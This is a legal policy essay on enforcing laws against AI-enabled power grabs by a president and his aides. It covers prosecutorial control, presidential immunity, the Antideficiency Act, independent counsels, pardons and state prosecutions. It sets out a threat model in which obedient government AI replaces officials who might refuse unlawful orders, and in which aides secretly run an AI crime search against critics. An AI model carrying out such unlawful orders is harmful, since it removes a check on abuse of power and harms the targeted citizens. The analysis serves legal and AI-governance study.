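# Enforcing laws against AI-enabled power grabs without relying on executive prosecutors

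## Why a law against power grabs may go unenforced

An AI-enabled power grab is the use of advanced AI by a small group, such as a head of state and close aides, to seize power or to escape legal limits on it. The idea comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought. Congress could make such conduct a crime, but federal prosecutors answer to the president, the person such a law would most need to restrain. American law has other ways to hold officials to a statute, including private lawsuits, state prosecutions, court orders and impeachment. Their value depends on how badly federal prosecution fails.

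Forethought's scenarios include military robots that obey one man, but also the slower process that political scientists call backsliding, in which a head of state works inside the political system to remove the checks on him. AI could help him do this even without robots, because governments hold many legal powers that they lack the staff to use in full. Cheap AI labour would make up for the shortage, and a leader could then enforce the law selectively against opponents.

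### Officials who refuse

Until now, a president who wanted something illegal done has needed people to do it, and some have refused. In 2004 the Justice Department concluded that certain warrantless wiretapping programmes were illegal, but President George W. Bush declared them lawful. A handful of senior officials then threatened to resign, and the White House gave way. *Writing a Rule for the Aegis* (Squires, 2025) recounts that many of them made the threat because they feared criminal investigation. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites this as an example of the check that AI staff might remove.

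O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, explains why soldiers and civil servants can act as a check on the president. They have their own values, owe an independent duty to the law, and lack many of the president's legal protections. Software built to obey lacks these reasons to refuse an unlawful order, and the threat of prison or a damaged career cannot deter it.

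Civil servants can also frustrate a president quietly, when they drag their feet, misread guidance, or never learn what he wants. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that AI could end this too. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, imagines a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts that checks every memo in the government against his preferences. He thinks existing tools are nearly good enough, whereas Forethought, writing in April 2025, had in mind systems far more capable than those of the time. Forethought also expected strong pressure to make government AI follow the law and not merely its leader. That pressure may well succeed, and it could take the form of a statute. But someone has to enforce a statute, and criminal penalties deter only people. If AI replaces most of the people in a chain of command, fewer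 remain who could be deterred or could testify afterwards.

### Who decides whether to prosecute

In a federal criminal case, investigators, often from the FBI, usually take their evidence to a Justice Department prosecutor, who decides whether to seek charges. The prosecutor answers to the attorney general, whom the president oversees and can dismiss.

An outsider who believes the department is ignoring a crime has little recourse. In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), a mother asked a federal court to stop a Texas prosecutor from refusing to charge her child's father with failing to pay support. The Supreme Court rejected her suit. It held that a private citizen has no legally recognised interest in whether the state prosecutes someone else, and that jailing the father would not necessarily have got her paid.

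*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) extended much the same deference to regulatory agencies. Prisoners on death row wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections. The agency declined, and the Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce, partly because agencies have to ration staff and money. Courts can set the presumption aside where Congress has written guidelines for the agency to follow in enforcing the statute, so a law on government AI could include such guidelines to make review possible. Although the presumption still stands, Rozenshtein points out that AI weakens the scarcity argument for it, because once a system can detect every violation, leaving one alone is a choice.

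### What *Trump v. United States* changed

Since Watergate, presidents had mostly stayed out of individual prosecutions, but more by custom than by law. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidential control over prosecutions a constitutional basis. A grand jury had indicted Donald Trump on charges of trying to overturn the 2020 election. The indictment alleged that he pressed the acting attorney general to open sham investigations into election fraud and threatened to replace him when he resisted. The Court held that only the executive branch may decide which crimes to investigate and prosecute, and that the president keeps this authority even if the investigations are shams or serve an improper purpose.

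On immunity from prosecution the Court sorted a president's acts by their connection to the office:

- For acts within his exclusive constitutional powers, such as directing the Justice Department's investigations, a former president has absolute immunity.
- For other official acts, out to the "outer perimeter" of his responsibilities, he has at least presumptive immunity. Prosecutors must show that a charge would pose no danger of intrusion on the authority and functions of the executive branch.
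- For unofficial acts he has none.

Judges may not consider the president's motives when deciding whether an act was official, and they may not call an act unofficial merely because it allegedly broke a generally applicable law. The bar on considering motives especially weakens a statute against power grabs, because purpose is often all that separates a power grab from ordinary law enforcement. A sitting president is even harder to prosecute, because the Justice Department has long taken the view that the Constitution forbids it.

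The Court granted this immunity to presidents but did not address their subordinates. Price, in *Even if the President is Immune, His Subordinates are Not*, finds this reassuring because presidents must act through others. Chief Justice Marshall ruled in 1804 that a presidential order does not make an unlawful act lawful. An aide who carries out a criminal order therefore still risks prison, in some cases under state laws, which the president's pardon power does not cover.

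Morrison (2025), in *All the President's Men*, thinks the Supreme Court's ruling on presidential immunity also protects aides who act on the president's orders, at least in law enforcement. He distinguishes two kinds of immunity. Most immunities are "remedial", which means they block a particular sanction, such as damages, while the act itself stays unlawful. A "substantive" immunity means that Congress had no power to restrict the act in the first place. Morrison reads the Court's holding on investigations as substantive. He argues that an aide who carries out an investigation on the president's orders is exercising the president's power, so Congress cannot restrict the aide if it cannot restrict the president. On that reading, an official who ran a sham investigation on the president's instructions would be safe from both criminal charges and court orders. Morrison doubts that the justices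 meant this, and he proposes ways to confine the ruling.

Squires raises a similar worry with a different argument. The Supreme Court protected presidents so that fear of prosecution would not make them timid, and the same reasoning could apply to any senior official. The Court has used similar reasoning to protect aides before. On the day in 1982 when it gave presidents absolute immunity from damages suits over their official acts, it gave their aides a weaker immunity. Evidence could also be a practical obstacle, Squires adds. Under *Trump*, a president's trial must exclude testimony and private records that probe his immune acts, and a similar rule in an aide's trial could exclude the evidence of who ordered what.

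Aides have already argued that they share the president's immunity. The disciplinary panel in Washington rejected this argument from Jeffrey Clark, a Justice Department official who faced professional discipline over the 2020 election, because the Supreme Court's immunity ruling concerned only the president. Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff, asked the Supreme Court to let him raise immunity defences in federal court, but it declined to hear his case. One federal appeals judge, in a separate opinion in a related case, showed some sympathy for protecting officers who carry out presidential directives. When Squires published in 2025, no federal court had ruled on whether the president's immunity extends to aides.

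Price has the better reading of the Court's decision, which gave immunity only to the president. But Morrison's argument is strongest against a law that tells federal agencies how they may investigate crime, as a law on government AI might have to do. Such a law would regulate the function that the Court called exclusive. An aide's defence lawyers could argue that Congress had no power to pass it, without claiming the president's immunity. They could make this argument as readily in a civil case as in a criminal one.

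### The record of the Antideficiency Act

Executive officials can already be imprisoned for exceeding limits set by Congress. The Antideficiency Act, which dates from 1870, forbids them to spend or commit money that Congress has not appropriated. *Antideficiency Act Background*, an archived page of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, compares the rule to having enough money in the bank before making a payment. The Act also bars agencies from accepting unpaid services except in emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Shutdowns*, officials who violate the Act face discipline, up to suspension without pay or removal, and willful violations are crimes. The maximum penalty is a $5,000 fine and two years in prison.

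O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, models his proposal on this Act. He wants Congress to forbid AI in the government functions most open to abuse unless Congress has approved the particular deployment. Officials who willfully break the ban, and vendors who willfully help them, would face civil and criminal penalties. The Act's record is therefore probably the closest evidence we have of how his proposal would work in practice.

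No one appears ever to have gone to prison for violating the Antideficiency Act. American Action Forum, a policy institute, reported in 2016 that GAO knew of no federal employee who had been prosecuted or convicted under it. Legal experts said the same in Roll Call's *Spending law unenforceable if the president wants to violate it* (2025). Even discipline is rare, and American Action Forum counted only eight employees suspended or removed since 2005.

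Agencies do violate the Antideficiency Act, even though no one has been prosecuted under it. They must report their own breaches to the president and Congress, with a copy to GAO. GAO received fifteen reports in fiscal 2023, nine in fiscal 2024 (one a correction to an older report) and nine in fiscal 2025. Most breaches are inadvertent, and agencies correct them by moving money between accounts. Few would interest a prosecutor in any administration. The threat of prosecution may also deter violations without any trials. American Action Forum quotes a tax official who testified that colleagues took the Act "very seriously" because of its criminal penalties. The lack of prosecutions is therefore weak evidence about how the Act affects careless employees, and better evidence about what happens when top officials order a violation.

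During a government shutdown in October 2025, President Trump directed the Pentagon to pay troops out of funds meant for research, procurement and housing. Democratic-leaning lawyers called this an unprecedented violation of the Antideficiency Act, while the administration said the payments were legal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can investigate such a dispute and publish a finding, but it cannot punish anyone. David Super, a budget-law scholar at Georgetown, told Roll Call that both of the Act's remedies, prosecution and discipline, require agencies under the White House's political control to act. An administration that has declared its own conduct legal is very unlikely to charge its defence secretary for it.

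A later administration could bring charges over those payments. The limitation period for federal crimes is generally five years, so a president who took office in January 2029 would have until the autumn of 2030. Past practice gives little reason to expect charges. GAO found that agencies had misused funds in the 2018–19 shutdown, and the Biden administration had about three years to act when it took office, but Super knew of no attempt to prosecute. He cautions that those breaches were much less serious than the ones alleged in 2025, which makes the precedent imperfect.

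### Enforcement without a prosecutor

No court has settled whether anyone else could enforce the Act. A plaintiff would first need standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The plaintiff would also need a private right of action, which is a legal entitlement to sue over a breach of the law. Super guesses that the Supreme Court would be sceptical that such a right exists. Without one, federal employees might win a ruling that lets them refuse to make an improper payment, but not an order stopping the government from making it. Congress usually lacks the kind of injury needed for standing.

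These are questions of civil rather than criminal enforcement. Only a government can bring criminal charges, which it must prove beyond reasonable doubt, and the penalty is a fine or prison. A government, a company or a private person can bring a civil case. The plaintiff normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and asks for money or a court order.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, so it can halt a programme while it is running. Courts have long refused to issue injunctions against the president over his official duties. Schmidt lists this rule in *Immunity After Trump* alongside the president's immunity from damages and from prosecution. Plaintiffs get around the rule by suing the officials who carry out the president's orders.

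The president owes no damages (money for harm already done) for his official acts. Most other officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they broke clearly established law. As Morrison notes, it does not protect them from prosecution or injunctions.

Under sovereign immunity, nobody may sue the government itself unless it has consented, usually by statute. Congress has consented to some kinds of suit. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, lets people harmed by unlawful agency action seek a court order but not damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for money over some wrongs by federal employees.

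### A secret search for crimes

O'Keefe describes an AI system that combines data the government already holds or can lawfully obtain, including intelligence, security-camera footage and mortgage applications. The system then looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It would probably find thousands of offences that nobody had noticed. A malicious government could also use it against its opponents and ignore its allies' offences.

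Suppose Congress has barred federal agencies from using AI in criminal investigations without congressional approval, and has made willful violation a crime for both officials and vendors. The White House then has a few aides secretly use a vendor's system to search merged agency data for crimes by the president's critics. Such targeting is plausible. Morrison cites an April 2025 memorandum in which President Trump singled out a former official for denying that the 2020 election was stolen and told the attorney general to review the man's conduct in government.

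Some of the wrongdoing the system finds will be real. One critic misstated his income on a mortgage application years ago, and a prosecutor who receives the tip can build an ordinary fraud case on it. The critic could argue that the government singled him out, but defendants seldom win with that argument, and he would first have to learn how the tip arose. The aides and the vendor have committed a federal crime, but the attorney general would have to charge them and serves the president who wanted the search. That president can also pardon them before he leaves office. Nobody outside the White House and the vendor knows that the search took place.

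## Prosecutors outside the president's control

The aides who ran the secret search were safe because only the attorney general could charge them. The most direct remedy would be a prosecutor whom the president cannot dismiss. Congress has had reason to want one, because presidents have fired prosecutors who were investigating their administrations. Ulysses Grant appointed John Henderson to investigate the "Whiskey Ring", a group of distillers who bribed tax officials. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, Grant fired him when the evidence began to point to the president's own secretary. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered the firing of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out the order, and the next official in line fired Cox. Congress responded in 1978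 with a law that put such prosecutors largely outside the president's control.

### How the 1978 statute worked

The Ethics in Government Act covered the president, the vice-president, cabinet members, senior White House and Justice Department officials, and a few others such as the director of the CIA. *Independent Counsel Provisions* (Maskell 1998) describes the procedure. When the attorney general received information that one of these people had broken federal criminal law, he or she had 30 days to decide whether the information was specific and its source credible. If so, the attorney general had another 90 days, extendable once by 60, for a preliminary investigation. Congress limited the attorney general's powers at this stage so that the president's own appointee could not settle the matter. The attorney general could not issue subpoenas, convene a grand jury or grant immunity, and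 could seldom close a case on the ground that the official had lacked criminal intent.

If there were reasonable grounds to investigate further, or if the 90 days ran out without a decision, the attorney general had to ask a panel of three federal judges to appoint an independent counsel. The chief justice appointed the judges for two-year terms. The panel chose the counsel and set the limits of the investigation. Within those limits, the counsel had all the powers of the Justice Department and an open-ended budget, and could go to court when the government withheld evidence on national security grounds. Only the attorney general could dismiss a counsel, and only for "good cause" or for a disability or similar impairment. A dismissed counsel could challenge the dismissal in court.

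The process was weakest at the start, because only the attorney general could ask the judges for a counsel and no court could review a refusal. Members of the congressional judiciary committees could request one, but the attorney general only had to give them a written answer. Two federal appeals courts held that members of the public could not sue to force even a preliminary investigation. An attorney general who was personally involved had to step aside, but the decision then passed to the next most senior official in the same department. So a leak about the secret search would have helped only if someone near the top of the president's Justice Department had chosen to act on it.

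### What the counsels achieved

The judges appointed counsels for 20 investigations between 1979 and 1998. These had cost about $229 million by September 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsels Appointed Under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978*, and five of them account for nearly nine-tenths of that. Twelve produced no indictments. Only two of the officials the counsels set out to investigate had convictions that survived appeal. Michael Deaver, a former aide to Ronald Reagan, was convicted of perjury, and Henry Cisneros, Bill Clinton's housing secretary, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and was later pardoned.

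These figures understate how effective the counsels were. Some of the allegations were flimsy, and clearing an innocent official is a proper result. Two of the earliest cases concerned alleged cocaine use by aides to Jimmy Carter, and one of those investigations cost $3,300. Counsels also convicted many people who were not their main targets. An investigation of housing grants under Reagan produced 11 guilty pleas and six convictions at trial, although the counsel never charged the housing secretary.

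Iran-Contra is the closest of these cases to an AI-enabled power grab, because White House staff secretly ran a policy that Congress had tried to prevent. They sold arms to Iran and passed profits to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The judges appointed Lawrence Walsh in December 1986. He obtained seven guilty pleas and four convictions at trial, and indicted three more people.

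Many of the Iran-Contra prosecutions were later undone. Congress had given two of the central figures, Oliver North and John Poindexter, immunity in return for their testimony. An appeals court overturned Poindexter's convictions because prosecutors had, in effect, used that testimony against him, and North's convictions were thrown out for the same reason. The CIA refused to release classified information that one of its former station chiefs needed for his defence, so a court dismissed his indictment. President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other defendants. The five remaining convictions were of a fundraiser, a businessman, the head of a public-relations firm, a retired general and a former CIA agent, none of whom had held a government post during the affair.

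Walsh's inquiry took almost seven years and cost $47.9 million. The statute worked as Congress intended, since nobody fired him, but it did not protect the prosecution itself. A case about a secret government AI system would probably also depend on classified records, which the administration under investigation would control.

### *Morrison v. Olson*

The Supreme Court upheld the statute 7–1 in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). A House committee suspected Theodore Olson, a Justice Department official, of giving false testimony to Congress, and two of his colleagues of obstructing its inquiry. The judges appointed a counsel, Alexia Morrison, to investigate Olson alone. She had subpoenas issued to all three officials, who argued that her office was unconstitutional.

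Their first argument concerned her appointment. The Constitution requires the president to nominate "principal" officers and the Senate to confirm them, but Congress may let courts appoint "inferior" ones. Chief Justice Rehnquist held that the independent counsel was an inferior officer because the attorney general could remove her and she had one temporary task, within limits the judges had set.

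The three also argued that the limits on dismissal took away the president's control of prosecution. Rehnquist agreed that prosecution is an executive function, but he decided the question by asking whether the limits stopped the president from carrying out his constitutional duties. He concluded that they did not, because the attorney general could still dismiss a counsel for good cause and because no counsel could be appointed unless the attorney general asked for one.

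Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, writing that the Constitution gives the president "all of the executive power". He argued that prosecuting crimes is an executive power, so Congress could not give any of that power to someone outside the president's control. He also feared that a prosecutor whose only case was against one person would lose all sense of proportion.

The attorney general's veto over appointments was the old law's worst defect as a check on the president's circle, but it was also one of the reasons the majority upheld the law. A new statute that let Congress or a court start the process would be a stronger check but harder to defend in court.

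### Why Congress let the law lapse

The statute expired every five years unless Congress renewed it. It lapsed in 1992, Congress revived it in 1994, and it lapsed for good on 30 June 1999. By then both parties had seen independent counsels investigate their own administrations. Walsh had investigated Reagan's. Kenneth Starr had started with a land deal in Arkansas and eventually sent the House the report that led to Clinton's impeachment. Starr's investigation and its successors cost $73.6 million.

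According to the encyclopaedia article *Independent Counsel (Update)*, critics complained that counsels could spend years on a single matter, and more money than any ordinary prosecutor could. Other critics thought the law was too weak. Janet Reno, Clinton's attorney general, had declined to seek a counsel over fundraising for his 1996 campaign, and no court could review her decision. In 1999 two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a bill to correct the statute and renew it for five years, but Congress did not pass it (*Independent Counsel Reform Act of 1999*, Congressional Record, 1999). A future Congress might enact a similar law after a scandal, but the history suggests that support would fade once each party had been investigated under it.

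The Justice Department replaced the independent counsel statute with its own regulations on "special counsels". The attorney general decides whether to appoint one and chooses the person, and no judge takes part. The regulations allow dismissal only for misconduct, conflict of interest or other good cause, in wording much like the old law's. But the attorney general can overrule a special counsel's decisions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsel Law Expiration and the Appointment of "Special Counsels"* (2002) explains. The department can also repeal the regulations, because it wrote them.

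Special counsels have still done serious work. Jack Smith brought the election case against former president Donald Trump that led to the Supreme Court's immunity ruling. But he did so under Joe Biden, Trump's successor and opponent, and he dropped the case when Trump won the 2024 election. The regulations give much less protection to a special counsel who investigates the staff of a sitting president.

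### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Any attempt to bring back the old law would now have to overcome *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, a business regulator, without giving any of the reasons the statute required. The Court overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that allowed Congress to protect members of such commissions from dismissal at will.

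Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that because the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, the president must be free to remove officials who use that power on his behalf. Roberts counted the FTC's power to file lawsuits for the United States as part of core executive authority and held that Congress may not separate it from the executive branch. That almost certainly rules out a permanent prosecution agency whose leaders the president could dismiss only for cause.

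The legality of a temporary counsel on the 1978 model is harder to determine. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not explicitly address inferior officers, which is how *Morrison v. Olson* classified independent counsels. Roberts cited *Morrison* as evidence that the Court had already abandoned the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor*, but he did not overrule *Morrison*, so lower courts must still follow it. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, described the ruling as one about principal officers. Court-appointed prosecutors are also not new, since judges may already appoint them for contempt of court.

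The opinion's reasoning points the other way. Roberts quoted James Madison's description of a "chain of dependence" running from the lowest officers up to the president. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that little in this reasoning limits it to principal officers, and that the government's lawyer had not denied this at oral argument. Protection from removal is also harder to defend for an independent counsel than for an FTC commissioner. The FTC writes rules and decides disputes as well as bringing cases, whereas a counsel only investigates and prosecutes, which are functions that *Trump v. United States* had already called exclusive to the executive branch.

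The Court has also moved from asking how much a limit on dismissal interfered with the president's work, as it did in 1988, to asking whether the official used executive power at all, as it did in 2026. The newer test is close to the one in Scalia's 1988 dissent. A new independent counsel law would probably win in the lower courts and lose in the Supreme Court, because even if the three 2026 dissenters voted to uphold it, it would still need two votes from the six justices in that year's majority.

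A counsel might be out of office long before the courts finally decide whether the removal was lawful, and an investigation could easily stall in the meantime. After a district judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, the Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered her case.

In earlier cases the Court has struck out an unconstitutional protection from dismissal and left the rest of the statute standing. If it did the same to a new independent counsel law, the result could be a counsel whom judges choose and the president can fire. Firing that counsel would at least attract public attention, as it did when Nixon had the Watergate special prosecutor fired. Congress can also create its own investigators, who would have no power to prosecute. *Slaughter* repeats an older distinction between bringing lawsuits, which belongs to the executive, and powers "of an investigative and informative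 nature", which can assist Congress.

### Brazil's protected prosecutor

Under Brazil's constitution, the president needs the consent of an absolute majority of the Senate to dismiss the prosecutor-general, the country's chief federal prosecutor, before the term ends. The same majority must approve the appointment of the prosecutor-general, a career prosecutor who serves a renewable two-year term. American law forbids this kind of protection against dismissal. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's agreement before the president could fire a postmaster, and *Slaughter* reaffirmed that decision.

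Brazil's prosecutor-general is protected from dismissal, but the office did not act as a check on Jair Bolsonaro while he was president. Bolsonaro appointed Augusto Aras to the post in 2019 and reappointed him in 2021. A Senate inquiry recommended charges against Bolsonaro over his handling of the pandemic, but Aras brought none. A prosecutor who owes the job to the president and hopes to be reappointed may be reluctant to act, even when protected from dismissal. If Aras had brought charges, two-thirds of the lower house would still have had to authorise a trial of the sitting president.

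Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, lost the 2022 election. His successor appointed Paulo Gonet as prosecutor-general, and in February 2025 Gonet charged Bolsonaro with plotting a coup to stay in power. A Supreme Court panel convicted Bolsonaro that September by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. He began serving the sentence in November 2025, and his allies in Congress pressed for a law to shorten it.

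The prosecution relied heavily on people whose help Bolsonaro had needed. His former aide-de-camp cooperated with investigators, and the former commanders of the army and air force testified that he had discussed emergency measures with them after his defeat. If Bolsonaro had been able to rely on software instead of these men, the prosecution would have had fewer witnesses.

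## Pardons and state prosecutions of federal officials

Even a federal prosecutor whom the president cannot fire may lose cases to pardons, as Lawrence Walsh did over Iran-Contra. The Constitution lets the president pardon "Offences against the United States, except in Cases of Impeachment". This power does not cover state crimes, so the president cannot use a pardon to end a state prosecution.

### What a pardon covers

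The Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Garland* (1866) that the president may pardon any federal crime once someone has committed it, whether or not prosecutors have brought charges. The president needs nobody's consent and can pardon a whole class of people at once. Presidents have also pardoned people for any federal crimes they committed over a span of years.

*Ex parte Grossman* (1925) held that the pardon power extends to criminal contempt, the punishment for having disobeyed a court. Philip Grossman kept selling liquor in Chicago after a federal judge ordered him to stop, and was sentenced to a fine and a year in jail. President Coolidge lifted the jail term, but a lower court jailed Grossman anyway, and the Supreme Court freed him. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that criminal contempt, like any other conviction, punishes a past offence against federal authority. He said a pardon cannot lift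 civil contempt, which pressures someone to obey a court for the benefit of the other side in a lawsuit. He also answered the objection that a president could cripple the courts by pardoning everyone who defied them, saying that Congress could impeach such a president.

A presidential pardon cannot authorize future crimes, cancel damages owed to a victim or stop an impeachment. It also does not affect state convictions. In December 2025 President Trump announced a pardon for Tina Peters, a former county clerk whom a Colorado jury had convicted over a breach of election equipment. The pardon did not lead Colorado to release her, because her convictions were under state law.

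### Pardons since Watergate

Gerald Ford pardoned Richard Nixon on 8 September 1974, a month after Nixon resigned. Nobody had charged Nixon, and the pardon covered every federal offence he might have committed as president. Ford wanted to spare the country a long trial. His approval rating in Gallup's polls fell from 71% in August to 50% by the end of September, and he lost the 1976 election.

George H. W. Bush pardoned six men over Iran-Contra on Christmas Eve 1992, after he had lost re-election and voters could no longer punish him. One was Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, whose trial was less than two weeks away. Bush had been vice-president during the affair, and the trial might have produced evidence about him. He said the men had acted out of patriotism and that prosecutors were treating policy differences as crimes, but Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel, accused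 him of completing a cover-up.

In 2017 Trump pardoned an official who had defied a court. Joe Arpaio, the sheriff of the county around Phoenix, had kept detaining people on suspicion of being in the country illegally after a federal judge ordered him to stop. Another judge convicted him of criminal contempt in July, and Trump pardoned him less than four weeks later, before sentencing. The order against the sheriff's office stayed in force. A president could likewise pardon aides who ignored a court order to shut down an AI system, though the order would still bind them.

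On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 people over the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. He commuted the sentences of 14 members of two militant groups, the Oath Keepers and the Proud Boys, and pardoned everyone else convicted over the attack. He also told the attorney general to drop the roughly 300 remaining cases. Prosecutors had charged about 600 of the defendants with assaulting or obstructing police.

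In November 2025 Trump pardoned 77 people linked to the false electors of 2020, including Mark Meadows, Jeffrey Clark and his lawyer Rudy Giuliani. Electors formally cast each state's votes for president, and in seven states that Joe Biden won, Trump's supporters signed certificates naming themselves as the electors. None of the 77 faced federal charges at the time, so the pardon had little immediate effect, but it prevents later administrations from charging them federally over the scheme. The pardon excluded Trump himself.

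In his last hours in office, Biden also pardoned people who had not been charged, including several relatives and the members of Congress who had investigated the Capitol attack, because he feared that Trump's Justice Department would pursue them for political reasons. Such early pardons can protect critics of a vindictive incoming president, which is a reason to be cautious about abolishing them.

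### How the hope of a pardon affects witnesses

Prosecutors usually build a case against a senior official by first charging an aide and offering a lighter sentence in return for testimony. An aide might expect one year in prison if he testifies and five years if he stays silent, without a pardon. If testifying would rule out a pardon, silence gives him the shorter expected sentence once he puts the chance of a pardon above 80%. A smaller chance is enough if he thinks a jury might acquit him.

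Paul Manafort, Trump's 2016 campaign chairman, faced such a choice. He agreed in September 2018 to cooperate with Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference in that election, but a judge later found that he had lied to Mueller's team. Trump had praised him for refusing to "break" and had declined to rule out a pardon. Mueller's report concluded that Trump's conduct could have influenced Manafort's decision whether to cooperate. Trump pardoned him in December 2020. In Brazil, by contrast, Bolsonaro's former aide-de-camp made his deal with investigators after Bolsonaro had left office and could no longer pardon anyone.

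Relying on a pardon is still risky, because nobody can make a president keep a promise. Trump left office in January 2021 without pardoning the Capitol rioters, and many of them had served their sentences by the time he returned. A pardoned witness also can't refuse to answer questions on the ground that he might incriminate himself, unless he could still face state charges. So the threat of a state case deters an aide from breaking the law, but may make him harder to question afterwards.

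### Self-pardons and limits set by Congress

No president has tried to pardon himself, and no court has ruled on whether one could. Those who believe a president can pardon himself rely on the Constitution's text, which excludes state crimes and impeachment from the pardon power but not the president's own offences. Four days before Nixon left office, Justice Department lawyers concluded that a president cannot pardon himself, because nobody may be the judge in his own case. They suggested that a president could instead declare himself temporarily unable to serve, receive a pardon from the vice-president and then take back his powers.

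Supporters and opponents of self-pardons both cite an exchange at the Constitutional Convention of 1787. Edmund Randolph wanted to exclude treason from the pardon power, because the president might himself be guilty of it. James Wilson replied that a guilty president could be impeached and prosecuted, and the delegates voted Randolph's proposal down. Supporters stress that the delegates foresaw a criminal president and added no exception for him. But Wilson's reply makes little sense if such a president could pardon himself before being prosecuted, so the exchange favours the opponents. The question may matter less than it seems in a power grab, because the president already has immunity for many official acts and nobody doubts that he can pardon the aides who helped him.

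Congress has little power to restrict pardons. *Garland* held that Congress can neither limit the effect of a pardon nor exclude any class of offender from receiving one. After the Civil War, Congress tried to make courts treat a pardon as proof of disloyalty when the recipient claimed compensation for seized property, and the Supreme Court struck that law down in *United States v. Klein* (1871). In *Trump v. United States*, the Court named pardons among the president's exclusive powers. Courts would almost certainly strike down a clause in an AI law that made offenders ineligible for pardon.

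Other proposals leave the pardon in place and regulate the dealings around it. Someone who pays for a pardon commits bribery, although charging the president who sold it would now be very hard. The Protecting Our Democracy Act, which passed the House in 2021 but never became law, would have confirmed that bribery law covers pardons and declared self-pardons void. It would also have required the Justice Department to send Congress its files on certain pardons, such as those for a president's relatives. This disclosure rule would have the best chance in court because it does not change what a pardon does. Brazil's Supreme Court went much further in 2023. It annulled a pardon for a congressman allied with Bolsonaro on the grounds that Bolsonaro had used the pardon power for personal ends. No American court has annulled a presidential pardon because of the president's motives.

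### Finding a state crime

A state prosecutor cannot enforce a federal ban on government AI, but can charge the same conduct if it is also a state crime. In the secret search of merged agency data, the aides might have broken into a computer, recorded private calls without consent or lied to a judge to get a warrant. State laws commonly punish all three. If the aides used only data that federal agencies already held, they may have committed no state crime.

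States cannot fill that gap with laws aimed at federal officers. On 17 November 2026, a federal judge permanently barred California from enforcing four provisions on masks, identification and related policies against federal officers (Silverman, *Top DHS Lawyer Slams States Prosecuting ICE Agents*). The same month, another judge blocked a Connecticut law regulating immigration agents and wrote that no state may obstruct the federal government's authorised officers (Police1, *Federal court blocks enforcement of Conn. law regulating ICE agents*, 2026). A state law on how federal officials may use AI would probably fail for the same reason. State prosecutors have a stronger legal basis for charging federal officers with ordinary crimes such as assault or fraud, because those laws apply to everyone in the state.

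The crime also needs a link to the state. White House aides work in the District of Columbia, which is not a state. The Justice Department prosecutes serious local crimes there, and the president can pardon those crimes. Under *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), however, a state can punish someone who acts elsewhere with the intent to cause harm inside the state and succeeds. Illinois might therefore charge an aide in Washington who hacked into a critic's computer in Chicago.

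The federal and state governments may each prosecute the same conduct. The Supreme Court reaffirmed this rule, known as dual sovereignty, by 7–2 in *Gamble v. United States* (2019). Alabama had convicted Terance Gamble of possessing a gun as a felon, and federal prosecutors then charged him over the same gun. He argued that the Constitution forbids two prosecutions for one offence. The Court held that an offence is a breach of one government's law, so conduct that breaks the laws of two governments is two offences. A federal pardon or acquittal therefore does not prevent a state trial.

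Some states give defendants more protection against a second prosecution than the Constitution does. In 2019 prosecutors in Manhattan charged Manafort with mortgage fraud, and a judge dismissed the case under New York law because a federal court had already tried him for much the same conduct. New York changed its law that year so that people close to a president could no longer use his pardon to block such charges, but the change did not prevent the dismissal.

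### Removal and Supremacy Clause immunity

A federal officer charged in a state court will usually try to move the case to federal court, which is called removal. The officer must show that the charge relates to his office and that he has a plausible federal defence. The state's lawyers still prosecute under state law, but a federal judge presides and the jurors come from a larger area. Removal does not let the president pardon the state charges. Former officials may not be able to use removal at all. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that Mark Meadows, a former White House chief of staff, could not move his Georgia case, partly because he was no longer in office.

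The judge then decides whether the officer has Supremacy Clause immunity, which protects acts that federal law authorised and that were necessary and proper to the officer's duty. Without some such protection, a hostile state could jail federal officers for doing their jobs. The doctrine comes from *In re Neagle* (1890). David Neagle, a deputy marshal guarding Justice Stephen Field, shot dead a man who attacked Field in a railway dining room. California held Neagle for murder, but the Supreme Court ordered his release. States have prosecuted federal officers since at least the early 1800s, often during conflicts over slavery, Prohibition and desegregation, according to Bryna Godar, a University of Wisconsin lawyer quoted in SAN's *Can a state prosecute a federal agent?*

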